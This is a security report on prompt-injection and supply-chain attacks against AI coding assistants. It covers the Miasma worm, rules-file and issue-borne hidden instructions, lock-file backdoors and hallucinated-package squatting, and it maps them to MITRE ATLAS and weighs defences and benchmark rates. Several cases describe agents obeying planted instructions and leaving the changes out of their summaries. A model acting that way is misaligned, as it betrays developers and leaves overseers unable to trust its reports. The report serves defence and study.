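Later that day, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. The public evidence doesn't show that all 73 were compromised, although several outlets said they were. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, an early account, called the link between the shutdown and the worm circumstantial. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* said the extent of the breach was unclear. SafeDep found the planted files in at least two of the 73, durabletask and a collection of sample code for fine-tuning language models.

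Microsoft confirmed part of this in a statement to Expert Insights (*Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*, 2026). It said it had temporarily removed some repositories while investigating "potential malicious content" and had restored all of them after a review. It also said it had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded content from the affected repositories. The statement does not include a count of infected repositories, so the figure of 73 should be read only as the number GitHub disabled.

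#### Removing it

A maintainer who reverts the malicious commit cleans only one branch of one repository. Phoenix Security found that the worm writes to every branch the stolen token can change. Clones and forks are separate copies and stay infected until their owners update or delete them. ATT&CK classifies this kind of spread through shared files as Taint Shared Content (T1080).

SafeDep advises anyone who cloned an affected project after 2 June to delete that copy without opening it, and to clone the project again from a commit before the attack. Uninstalling the project's npm package doesn't help, because the planted files are in the source repository. If the malware has already run, the developer's home directory needs cleaning as well. Phoenix Security says reinstalling the coding assistant doesn't remove the added entry, because it leaves the settings file in place.

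Taking these steps in the wrong order can delete the developer's files. Phoenix Security describes a background program that deletes the contents of the home directory when someone revokes the stolen GitHub token. In *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories*, Pires, Zi and colleagues found a similar trap in the version that reached Microsoft. Phoenix Security therefore recommends disconnecting the machine from the network, making a forensic copy of it, and only then revoking the token.

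Tenable instead advises replacing GitHub tokens immediately after installing any untrusted package, without waiting for proof of infection. If a machine infected with Miasma is still online, this could trigger the deletion. Waiting is also risky because the attacker can keep using the token to infect other repositories. A team can follow both recommendations by disconnecting the machine immediately and then revoking the token from another one.

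### The agent as a remote control

To control a machine remotely, an attacker normally has to install a program that receives orders. MITRE's *AI Agent* (T0108) describes an attacker who instead uses an agent already on the machine. A coding agent suits this purpose because it may be able to run commands, contact the internet and reach other services in the victim's network.

The attack begins with a prompt injection that changes what the agent does. The agent then fetches the attacker's commands with one tool and carries them out with others. MITRE adds that the attacker may instruct the agent not to report these actions to the user.

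Without persistence, this control ends with the session, because the agent acts only while the harness runs its loop. MITRE says the attacker may keep control through the agent's configuration (T0081) or its stored context (T0080). An instruction in either place can lead the agent to fetch new orders in each session. The attacker still has to wait for the developer or a scheduled job to start the agent. Stopping the agent interrupts the attack, but only removing the stored instruction prevents it from resuming. Limiting the agent's network access would also cut off the orders, unless they came through a site the agent is allowed to use.

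HiddenLayer demonstrated T0108 in its work on OpenClaw, using a web page to bring an agent under outside control. In September 2026, Mandiant reported a real intrusion that resembles the technique. According to Trent's summary, an attacker took over an active session with a coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant then recommended a poisoned package. Malware in the package stole credentials, and the attacker used a worm to spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The attacker controlled the assistant for at least one recommendation, but the summary doesn't show that the assistant continued to receive commands.

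Miasma also receives remote commands, but through its own program. Pires and colleagues found that this program searches GitHub every hour for a signed message from the worm's operator, then downloads and runs whatever the message points to. It needs no model or open session. The agent's settings only restart the worm, so T0081 applies and T0108 does not. A responder who removes the planted settings but misses this program leaves the attacker in control of the machine.

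## Generated code as the carrier of an attack

A coding assistant can leave an attack in a project even if nothing harmful happens on the developer's machine during the session. The assistant writes a line of code that an attacker wants, and the developer accepts it into the product. The line runs when somebody builds or uses the product, perhaps weeks later and on machines the assistant never had access to.

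Accepted code spreads through ordinary work. The developer commits it to the project's version history. After a maintainer merges it into the main branch, colleagues receive it with their next update and the build pipeline includes it in the next release. Customers then install the release, or the company runs it on its own servers. Other projects may copy the code or depend on it.

This delay makes some protections less useful. A sandbox around the agent limits what its commands can do during the session, but merged code runs with the product's access. A web application can usually read its customer database, which the agent may not have been able to reach. Deleting the planted text or uninstalling the assistant doesn't change code already in the product.

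With this method, the attacker can't be sure whether the developer will accept the code, whether a reviewer will miss it, or when the next release will come out. An attacker who only wants the keys on a developer's laptop has quicker methods, so this one mainly suits someone who wants access to the finished product or its users.

### The Rules File Backdoor

*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) described how a rules file could make an assistant write harmful code. Karliner and his colleagues at Pillar Security prepared a file that appeared to contain one harmless rule about good practice in HTML. Invisible Unicode characters in the file held an instruction to add a script from an outside website to every page.

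The researchers then asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page. The agent produced one that loaded the outside script, but didn't mention the script in its reply. GitHub Copilot did the same, according to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*.

The script would run later, in the browser of anyone who opened the page, and nothing harmful ran during the session itself. The page only linked to the script, so the attacker could change what visitors' browsers ran without touching the project again.

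A reviewer could have looked for signs of the attack in both the rules file and the generated page. The rules file looked harmless in a code editor and on the GitHub page where maintainers approve pull requests. Karliner calls the attack "virtually invisible" to developers and security teams, but this is true only of the instruction, since the resulting link in the generated page was ordinary, visible text. The assistant's summary did not mention the link, so a developer would have had to read the page itself to see the unfamiliar web address. Karliner's advice includes checking generated code for unexpected references to outside resources.

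He also lists changes that would be harder to spot, such as weak encryption, login checks with a subtle gap, and debugging code that sends credentials out. The demonstration covered only the script, and Karliner gives no success rate. The high success rates in the AIShellJack tests don't show how often this kind of attack works, because they measured commands the assistant ran, not code it wrote.

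Both vendors initially said that users were responsible:

- Pillar told Cursor about the problem on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and kept to that position two days later, after Pillar had sent more detail.
- GitHub replied on 12 March, the day it received the report, that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions.
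- On 1 May, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text.

The vendors' position is reasonable for the generated page, which a developer can read. It is much weaker for the rules file, because the developer could not see the text they were supposed to check. GitHub's warning helps people who view the file on its website, but not a developer who copies a rules file from a forum straight into an editor. The warning also doesn't change what the assistant receives.

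### The nine steps of AML.CS0041

MITRE lists the Rules File Backdoor as case study AML.CS0041 and divides it into nine steps.

| Step | ATLAS entry | Tactic | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stage Capabilities (T0079) | Resource Development | The researchers put a script on a public website. |
| 2 | LLM Prompt Crafting (T0065) | Resource Development | They wrote instructions for the assistant. |
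| 3 | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) | Defense Evasion | They hid the instructions in a rules file. |
| 4 | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software (T0010.001) | Initial Access | They could have shared the file in public collections. |
| 5 | Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) | Persistence | Users fetch the file, and it replaces their assistant's rules. |
| 6 | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (T0051.000) | Execution | The assistant reads the file and follows the instructions. |
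| 7 | LLM Jailbreak (T0054) | Defense Evasion | The text presents the script as a security requirement. |
| 8 | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation (T0067) | Defense Evasion | The assistant's reply leaves out the change. |
| 9 | User Harm (T0048.003) | Impact | The harmful code could reach a product and its users. |

Some of these steps did not happen. MITRE writes that the researchers "could have uploaded" the file and that the code "could end up" in a product. The wording of step 5 suggests that real users fetched the file, but Karliner mentions no such users, and PromptRiskDB's *Rules File Backdoor* classifies the case as an exercise.

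MITRE classifies step 6 as direct injection, which is also debatable because the text came from an attacker, not from the assistant's user. MITRE may have done so because a harness treats a rules file as standing instructions from the user.

The only step MITRE lists under Execution is the model following the hidden instruction. The script later runs in a visitor's browser, but MITRE doesn't list this as a separate step, and it would fall under Impact. The only Persistence step concerns the rules file. A responder who used the case study as a checklist might therefore clean the rules file but leave the altered web pages online.

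### A backdoor in a pull request

In August 2025 Trail of Bits showed how a stranger could get harmful code into a project without supplying a rules file. The researchers built a small web application and opened an issue asking for Spanish and French versions. The issue also contained instructions that Copilot received but GitHub's page did not display. Once a maintainer assigned the issue to Copilot, the agent opened a pull request that added the two languages and a backdoor.

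The backdoor was in the project's lock file, which records the exact version of every package the project uses and where to download it. While working on the issue, Copilot ran a script that replaced the download address of one legitimate package with the address of an altered copy. The attack then continued without the agent:

1. The maintainer merges the pull request.
2. The next build downloads the altered package.
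3. The application starts and loads the package.
4. The attacker sends the application an ordinary web request containing a command, and the application runs it.

The researchers used the backdoor to read the list of user accounts on the machine running the application. They ran the application locally, so no real service was at risk.

Unlike Pillar's attack, this one needed a command to run during the session. A sandbox could have prevented it by blocking the script's download, but Copilot's network restrictions allowed the site that hosted the script. Once the address was in the lock file, no sandbox around the agent could affect what happened on the server.

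The issue looked like a normal request to the maintainer. The pull request contained the feature they had asked for, and its description did not mention the script. The changed address was visible in the list of changes, but it was in the lock file, which software writes and people seldom read. The translation feature needed a new package, so a change to that file also looked normal. Even a reviewer who noticed the address would have had to download the package to find the backdoor, because the package's code was not in the pull request. A program that compares each address in a lock file with the official package registry would have flagged the change.

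Trail of Bits expected the backdoor to pass review because programmers rarely check lock files and even more rarely check the addresses in them. That is plausible, but the researchers owned the project and did not test the pull request on independent reviewers. They left the pull request public so that readers could judge whether they would have caught the backdoor. They did not report a success rate for the injection.

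The account includes no response from GitHub, which later called Guan's similar attack on Copilot's agent a known limitation.

The disguised feature request that Microsoft's researchers found was aimed at a documentation site. It combined the route Trail of Bits used with an effect like the one Pillar demonstrated. The request suggests that attackers are interested in this method, but it doesn't show that planted code of this kind has reached users.

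### Packages that do not exist

An attacker can also exploit a mistake the model makes by itself. A language model writes a package name because it is a likely continuation of the text, and sometimes no such package exists. Normally the installation fails and the developer corrects the name. But if an attacker has registered a package under that name, the developer installs the attacker's code.

ATLAS divides the attacker's preparation into two techniques, both labelled "demonstrated" in July 2026. In Discover LLM Hallucinations (T0062), the attacker asks models for recommendations and notes which names don't refer to anything real. In Publish Hallucinated Entities (T0060), the attacker registers one of those names. The second technique also covers invented websites, commands, company names and email addresses. An assistant that writes a download address from memory could therefore give attackers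 the same opportunity.

The victim can't observe either step, because the attacker uses their own model account and a public registry. The first sign in the victim's systems is the installation. According to MITRE's *Discover LLM Hallucinations*, different models have produced the same invented names. The attacker therefore may not need to know which assistant the victim uses.

ATLAS case study AML.CS0022 describes a test of this attack. Researchers asked ChatGPT how to upload a model to Hugging Face, and it recommended a package called huggingface-cli. No package of that name existed, and the real tool is part of a different package. The researchers registered the name with an empty package and counted more than 30,000 downloads. PromptRiskDB's *ChatGPT Package Hallucination* attributes the research to the companies Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security and classifies it as an exercise.

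The figure of 30,000 shows that a package under an invented name can attract a lot of downloads, but not how many of them a model caused. Registries also count downloads by automated systems, and a person looking for Hugging Face's command-line tool might well guess the package's name.

MITRE's entries and case study don't give the share of answers that contain an invented package, so readers can't tell from them whether newer models make the mistake less often. An overall rate would also leave out how often the same name recurs, which matters to attackers because a name is worth registering only if many developers receive it.

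A coding agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself, so many invented names disappear before anybody merges the code. If an attacker has registered the name, the agent gets no error and may have little reason to distrust an unfamiliar package. Agents in IssueTrojanBench nearly always installed the attacker's package, although there the name came from a malicious issue and not from the model.

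An invented package can cause harm immediately if it contains a script that runs during installation. It can also cause harm later, because its name is now in the project's dependency list and every colleague and build job that installs those dependencies gets the attacker's package. The attacker may first publish a harmless version, which would pass a check on the day it is first installed, and add malicious code once enough projects use it. ATLAS calls this AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109).

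This attack doesn't require prompt injection. Checking each new package before adding it to the project can prevent it, but filtering what the assistant reads won't, because there is no planted text in an issue or a file.

### Which entries fit

ATLAS is better at describing how an attacker misleads the assistant than what the resulting code does. It has no technique specifically for an assistant writing a backdoor into a developer's project. Generate Malicious Commands (T0102) covers a different case, in which attackers use a model to produce commands for their own operation. T0053 can cover the assistant's edit to a file, and T0067 can cover a misleading summary of that edit.

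For the later steps, the choice is mostly between the supply-chain and user-execution entries in the two catalogues.

| What the analyst wants to record | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker tampers with a package or tool that developers use | T0010.001, if it is AI software or its configuration | Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools (T1195.001) |
| An attacker tampers with a product before its users receive it | T0010.001, if the product is AI software | Compromise Software Supply Chain (T1195.002) |
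| A person installs or runs the attacker's package | Malicious Package (T0011.001) | Malicious Library, under User Execution (T1204) |

The conditions in the ATLAS column limit when its techniques apply. MITRE defines T0010.001 as covering packages that are common in AI systems or part of the process of developing them. It also mentions configuration files and invented package names, so the technique fits a poisoned rules file and the ChatGPT case. In the Amazon Q incident, MITRE classifies the malicious commit under T0010.001 and its execution by users who upgraded under T0011.001. If an assistant wrote the same backdoor into an accounting program, ATT&CK's T1195.002 would be more accurate because the program would not be AI software.

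The Trail of Bits backdoor fits T1195.001 best. The attacker changed which copy of the package the project downloaded, without altering the official one. An invented package is different because there was no legitimate package to tamper with. MITRE's *User Execution*, in its entry on malicious libraries, separates backdoors in existing libraries from new packages that attackers create for people to install. An invented name belongs with the new packages, as does typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a name that resembles a popular one. T0060 differs from typosquatting in that it relies on a model's mistake instead of a person's.

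MITRE describes User Execution (T0011) as relying on a user to load, execute, interpret or otherwise use something unsafe. This description fits well when a developer installs the attacker's package. It fits less well when a scheduled build installs the package with nobody present, or when a visitor's browser runs a script from a web page. An analyst can stretch it to cover the maintainer who merged the code or the operator who deployed it, but should then specify who "the user" is.

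MITRE's *Malicious Package* adds that such a package may behave as the user expects. The translations in the Trail of Bits pull request would still have worked, so testing the new feature would not have revealed the backdoor.

### Whether a merged backdoor is persistence

MITRE defines persistence as techniques that attackers use to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". The Trail of Bits backdoor would meet that definition once the application was running on a server. Restarting the application would load the altered package again, and changing passwords wouldn't shut the attacker out because the attacker didn't need one. The backdoor would work much like a web shell, which is a program left on a web server so that an intruder can send it commands. ATT&CK already lists web shells under Persistence (T1505.003).

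However, the attacker had no access to the server before the maintainer deployed the code, so they had no access to maintain. The merge is how they got in, which makes it initial access. MITRE's case studies support this view. In the Rules File Backdoor, the generated code appears only under Impact, and the Amazon Q case study has no Persistence step. In AML.CS0049, about a poisoned skill, MITRE lists backdoors in the user's code among the possible harms.

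It is better to call a merged backdoor persistence if it gives the attacker repeated access to a running system, and to record the supply-chain step separately as the way in. The Trail of Bits backdoor meets this criterion. Pillar's script comes close, because the attacker could keep changing what visitors' browsers ran for as long as the link stayed in the page. A planted weakness in encryption does not meet it, because the weakness is a vulnerability that the attacker may exploit later, in a separate step.

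Persistence in this sense also differs from code remaining in the version history. A merged backdoor stays in every copy of the project until somebody removes it, but it doesn't let the attacker change the repository again. Reverting the change protects future builds, but customers who have already installed an affected release keep the backdoor until they update.

How far the code spreads depends on where it is. A changed lock file affects people who build the project from its repository, but other projects that use it as a library normally ignore its lock file. A backdoor in the source code would reach those projects too.

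If the harmful code came from a rules file, the team has to clean up both the code and the file. The product stays compromised until the code is removed, and the assistant may write it again in the next session if the file is left unchanged. T0081 covers the rules file, but ATLAS has no Persistence entry for harmful code in an ordinary product, so the team will need ATT&CK for that part.

### Planted flaws and ordinary mistakes

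Language models write insecure code even without an attacker. Several of the flaws that Karliner says a hidden rule could request, such as weak encryption or missing checks on user input, are also common mistakes by models and people. A planted flaw and an accidental one can be the same line of code, so the code alone may not show whether an attacker caused the flaw.

An unofficial address in a lock file is suspicious because package managers normally fill in those addresses. A script from a site that nobody on the team recognises is also suspicious. Neither proves an attack, because companies run their own package servers and many websites legitimately load scripts from outside suppliers.

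What the model read is better evidence. Investigators can use the version history to recover the rules file as it was at the time, and should check its raw characters as well as the visible text. They also need the original issue and, if the harness kept one, a record of the context. The assistant's own account is poor evidence because in both demonstrations the attacker's text instructed it not to mention the change.

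A team can also repeat the developer's request in an isolated environment, several times with the suspect text and several times without it. If the flaw appears only with the text, the text probably caused it. GitInject reports a difference of this kind, in which Claude reported a flaw in a pull request but approved the same code when a planted rules file was present. Failing to reproduce the flaw is weaker evidence, because the vendor may have changed the model or the harness since the original request.

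When a model invents a package name, the mistake becomes an attack only if somebody registers the name to exploit it. The dependency list looks the same before and after registration, but the registry shows when the package first appeared and who published it. A package that is newer than the model that recommended it deserves a close look.

Without evidence that somebody planted the flaw, a team should record an insecure line from an assistant as a vulnerability, not an attack. ATLAS describes what attackers do, so none of its techniques applies to an accidental error. The team repairs the line the same way in either case, but if somebody planted the flaw, the team also has to find the text that caused it and check everything else the assistant wrote while that text was in its context.

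## Defences and the steps they interrupt

Planted text does damage only if it enters the context, the model acts on it, the harness permits the tool call, and the call reaches something valuable. If the attack works through code, somebody must also merge that code. Each defence interrupts one of these steps, and most make the agent somewhat less useful.

| Stage | Defence | ATLAS mitigation | Main cost |
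|---|---|---|---|
| Text enters the context | Filter by author, remove hidden text, scan for attacks | Generative AI Guardrails (M0020), for scanning | The agent misses some legitimate text |
| Text enters the context | Record where saved notes came from and delete old ones | Memory Hardening | The agent loses some useful notes |
| The model obeys | Mark untrusted text and tell the model how to treat it | Generative AI Guidelines (M0021) | The model may ignore useful instructions in files |
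| The model obeys | Train the model to ignore embedded instructions | Generative AI Model Alignment (M0022) | The same |
| The harness permits the call | Limit the agent's tools and permissions | Permissions for privileged agents (M0026), single-user agents (M0027) and tools (M0028) | Setup work, and some tasks fail |
| The harness permits the call | Block some tools once untrusted text is in the context | Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data | Coding agents read untrusted text all the time |
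| The harness permits the call | Ask a person to approve the action | Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions (M0029) | Interruptions |
| The call reaches something valuable | Use a sandbox, a restricted network and separate components | Segmentation of AI Agent Components (M0032) | Downloads and tests may fail |
| Somebody merges the code | Review the code and check its dependencies | None written for agents | Reviewers' time |
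| Any stage | Keep records of prompts and tool calls | AI Telemetry Logging (M0024) | Storage and staff time |

The numbers come from PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS. MITRE's (2026) report on OpenClaw lists Memory Hardening and the restriction on untrusted data by name only. Vectra AI's *AI agent security* counts seven mitigations for agents in the July release of ATLAS, the same number as in the table.

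When MITRE published the OpenClaw report in February, it had no mitigations for Malicious Link (T0011.003), Escape to Host (T0105) or Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081), and the report marks them as "still under investigation". For text that arrives through a public form (T0093), which the report calls prompt smuggling, MITRE lists guardrails and restricted tool use as mitigations, but PromptRiskDB lists none.

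For prompt injection (T0051), MITRE mostly recommends filtering the text, shaping the model's behaviour or keeping logs. For tool invocation (T0053), PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool Invocation* adds tool permissions and segmentation, which are firmer limits.

### What enters the context

A harness can withhold text written by untrusted contributors from the model. Code hosts record who wrote each issue and comment, so this check doesn't depend on a model's judgement. It stopped every attack in the GitInject tests of workflow settings, but outsiders' contributions no longer received automatic reviews.

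A project that wants bug reports from strangers needs something less drastic. One option is a guardrail (M0020), a filter or second model that scans text before the agent reads it. Because attacks are rare, a filter that performed like the language models in Nakibly and Babo's GitHub study would hold back about 31 harmless items for every attack it caught. A filter built for the purpose may do better, but it would still have trouble detecting a harmful request that reads like an ordinary bug report.

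Notes saved to memory need their own check because the harness adds them to later sessions. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, user commands and the output of third-party skills in the same way, without trust levels or expiry dates. If a harness records the source of each note, it can keep notes from web pages out of future sessions or ask the user before saving them.

Popularity is a poor way to screen skills and tools. MITRE reports that a researcher who published a poisoned OpenClaw skill exploited weaknesses in the marketplace, and that the skill showed more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. PromptRiskDB's copy of the case study says 16 users downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours.

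### Whether the model obeys

The harness can mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. It may put the text between special markers or change it recognisably, for example by inserting a symbol between words. Standing instructions (M0021) then tell the model to treat marked text as information only. Microsoft calls this method spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses it to isolate untrusted input. The harness must also remove imitation markers from the outside text, since HiddenLayer's demonstration on OpenClaw relied on a web page that imitated the product's own control markers.

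Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) reported in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that marking cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2% with little effect on ordinary tasks. But the attackers in those tests did not adapt their text to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting, against attackers who did. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

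Training (M0022) changes the model itself. Developers expose the model to attacks and reward it for finishing the user's task without following the attacker's instructions. OpenAI produces many of its attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learned through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Because the attacker also improves, the model trains on more than a fixed list of known attacks.

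OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large gains from this approach. On OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, the attack success rate fell from 3.77%, TechRepublic's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. On an outside benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the improvement was about threefold. OpenAI uses GPT-Red in both training and testing, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

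#### The Gray Swan results

Gray Swan collects attacks in public competitions. A paper on one competition by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The version of the benchmark in the Astra card has 1,810 selected attacks on coding, computer use and other tool use. The benchmark estimates how often at least one of several attempts on the same scenario would succeed.

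The table combines OpenAI's results with those in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Published by | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
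| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | – | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Anthropic | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 27.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a rate of 20.0% in one card and 27.0% in the other, so the two companies must have used different attacks or settings. OpenAI also tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. The table therefore can't show that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra, but it does show that each company's newer model did better than its older one. Both sets of results mix coding with other work, so neither gives a rate for coding agents alone.

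Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports. The card also says that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its user less often than any other model in the comparison. This lower refusal rate matters for injection when the harness presents an attacker's text as the user's own, as it may with a rules file, because the model then has less basis for treating the source as untrusted.

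Small models are also getting better at ignoring hidden commands. Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's biggest models in tests of coding and computer use against attackers who adapt, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It was weaker on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a graphical interface. This is encouraging for projects that use a small model to sort issues, although the article gives no success rates.

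#### Which attacks the tests include

A model's rank can change with the test. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, had the lowest attack success rate, 2.94%, but it did worse than Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark. When Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks from GitHub, Luna was the only one of five models that followed any of them.

Results also depend on how the agent works. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Until recently, the companies did not test the same settings. A VentureBeat comparison from earlier in 2026 found that Anthropic published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

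A perfect score on a coding test doesn't show that an assistant can resist attacks that look like part of the task, such as the package installations in IssueTrojanBench. Better training against suspicious instructions may not help much when an instruction looks reasonable.

### What a 1% success rate adds up to

Suppose an attack succeeds in 1% of the runs in which an agent reads it. PYMNTS describes a rate of 1% against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk, and repetition shows why. The chance that one run goes well is 0.99. If the runs are independent, the chance that 200 in a row go well is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

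1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

If an attack succeeds in 1% of runs, the chance of at least one success passes 50% after 69 runs. If the success rate falls to 0.1%, the chance is only 18% after 200 runs but about 86% after 2,000. More resistant models therefore protect a project less if the project also runs its agents more often. Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than its predecessor for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), so a project could run it ten times as often for the same money.

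An exposed run is one in which the agent reads an attack. Nakibly and Babo rarely found hidden attacks, so an ordinary project may have very few exposed runs. But if every new issue starts an agent, an attacker can create 200 exposed runs by opening 200 issues.

The formula also shows that a test with no successful attacks proves little. An attack with a true success rate of 1% would fail every time in about 13% of 200-attempt tests.

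#### Where independence fails

Repeated runs are often not independent. Suppose that one planted text in a hundred always works on a certain agent and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one text at random and uses it 200 times has only a 1% chance of any success, because the outcome is the same every time. An attacker who tries 200 different randomly picked texts has an 87% chance.

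Published results show some of this effect. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
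| 100 | 63% | 99% |

After 100 attempts, the formula greatly overestimates the attack success rate, probably because the scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks succeed within a few attempts in the easy scenarios, and further attempts achieve little in the hard ones.

Other kinds of dependence increase the risk. An attacker who can read the agent's public replies can learn from each failure, so later attempts are more likely to succeed. One success can also affect many later runs if the agent saves the instruction in its memory or settings. Because thousands of projects use the same models and harnesses, a text that works on one project may work on many others the same day. The formula may overstate the risk to a single project, but the main danger for a vendor is that many customers are affected at once.

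### Plans that planted text cannot change

A harness can also limit what planted text is able to influence, so that less depends on the model recognising it. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step:

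1. The first model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make.
2. The interpreter runs the program.
3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or an address.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may see it. Before every tool call, it checks the values against a set of rules.

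Planted text can make the second model return a wrong value, but it can't add a step to the program. If a value from a stranger's document would determine where a private file goes, the rules can block the call or require the user's approval.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, with security guarantees that followed from its design, while an undefended system completed 84%. The difference is modest, but AgentDojo covers email, banking, travel and workplace chat, where the steps are often clear from the request. Somebody also has to write CaMeL's rules, which protect only against attacks their author anticipated.

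This design suits issue sorting. The first model never receives the issue, and the second can return only one label from a fixed list. If Cline's workflow had used this design, an instruction in an issue title could have produced a wrong label but could not have installed a package.

This approach is much less suited to open-ended programming. The steps for repairing a failing test depend on the error message and the contents of several files, so nobody can write the whole plan before the agent has read them. In the 0DIN demonstration, the harmful setup command came from an error message. Rules like CaMeL's could block a command from an error message, but they would also block a legitimate one in any project with similar setup notes.

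Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, which PYMNTS says uses information flow control to prevent indirect injection. Such software labels data and enforces rules about where the labelled data may go. It applies those rules the same way each time, however persuasive the text is. M0032 is the closest ATLAS mitigation to both designs, because they separate the component that reads untrusted text from the one that acts.

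### What the harness permits

Three ATLAS mitigations concern permissions. PromptRiskDB defines the one for privileged agents (M0026) as giving the agent only the access it needs for its designated task. According to PromptRiskDB, an agent that acts for one person should also have no permission that its user lacks (M0027). The third mitigation covers tools that several agents share (M0028).

The upper limit alone allows most coding agents too much access, as the Jira attack showed. It is more useful to consider what the current task needs. For example, an agent that explains a failing test does not need to post comments or change its own settings.

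A harness can also tighten permissions during a session. Under MITRE's restriction on untrusted data, an agent that has read text from an untrusted source loses some of its tools or needs approval to use them. Under a strict version of this rule, a coding agent would soon lose its terminal, since even an installed package's documentation comes from outside. A narrower version could apply only to tools that send data out or change something outside the project. The restriction also has to last as long as the untrusted text stays in the context. A 2024 demonstration on Google's Gemini showed that it isn't enough to restrict tools only during the turn in which the agent read the text.

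#### Approval by people and by models

MITRE's mitigation for human approval (M0029) takes into account the time approvals require. As quoted by PromptRiskDB, it recommends little oversight for minor, repetitive tasks and several approvers for actions with serious consequences. Asking for approval less often also makes people more likely to read the requests, since a developer who has approved 50 harmless file searches may not look closely at the next request.

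The approval prompt should show what the action will do and where the request came from. "Install this package, recommended in an issue from a new account" is more useful than the command alone. To show this, the harness must keep track of sources, as CaMeL does.

Some products now use a model to screen actions. Codex's Auto-review feature uses a second model to judge certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. If the model finds a command unsafe, the harness blocks it and tells the agent not to try anything similar. Anthropic has added a classifier that checks a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Such screening also works in a build pipeline, where there may be nobody to ask for approval.

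These features are closer to guardrails. They don't meet the definition of M0029, which allows other software to assist but leaves the final decision to a person. A second model that sees only the command will probably approve a setup script that downloads something harmful, as a person might.

OpenAI has also tested instructions that tell the model when to stop and ask. The tests used workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted unintended outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases. These stop-and-ask instructions reduced the rate of such outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. They work only if the model follows them, so a model that has accepted an attacker's instructions may never ask. An approval prompt that the harness enforces appears whether or not the model chooses to ask.

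#### Logging

Logging (M0024) can shorten an attack and show what needs cleaning up, although it doesn't stop an action. A useful log records each tool call and the text that entered the context before the call. A team should store the log where the agent can't change it, and keep secrets out of the log so that attackers can't steal them from there.

### What the machine can reach

A limited token restricts which repositories an agent can open, what it can do there and for how long. The limits apply even if the attacker steals the token.

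Some harnesses can also keep the token out of the sandbox. The agent sends its requests to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each request and adds the token before passing it on. An attacker who controls the agent then has no token to steal. The attacker can still use the token's permissions through the proxy while the session lasts, so limiting those permissions matters just as much.

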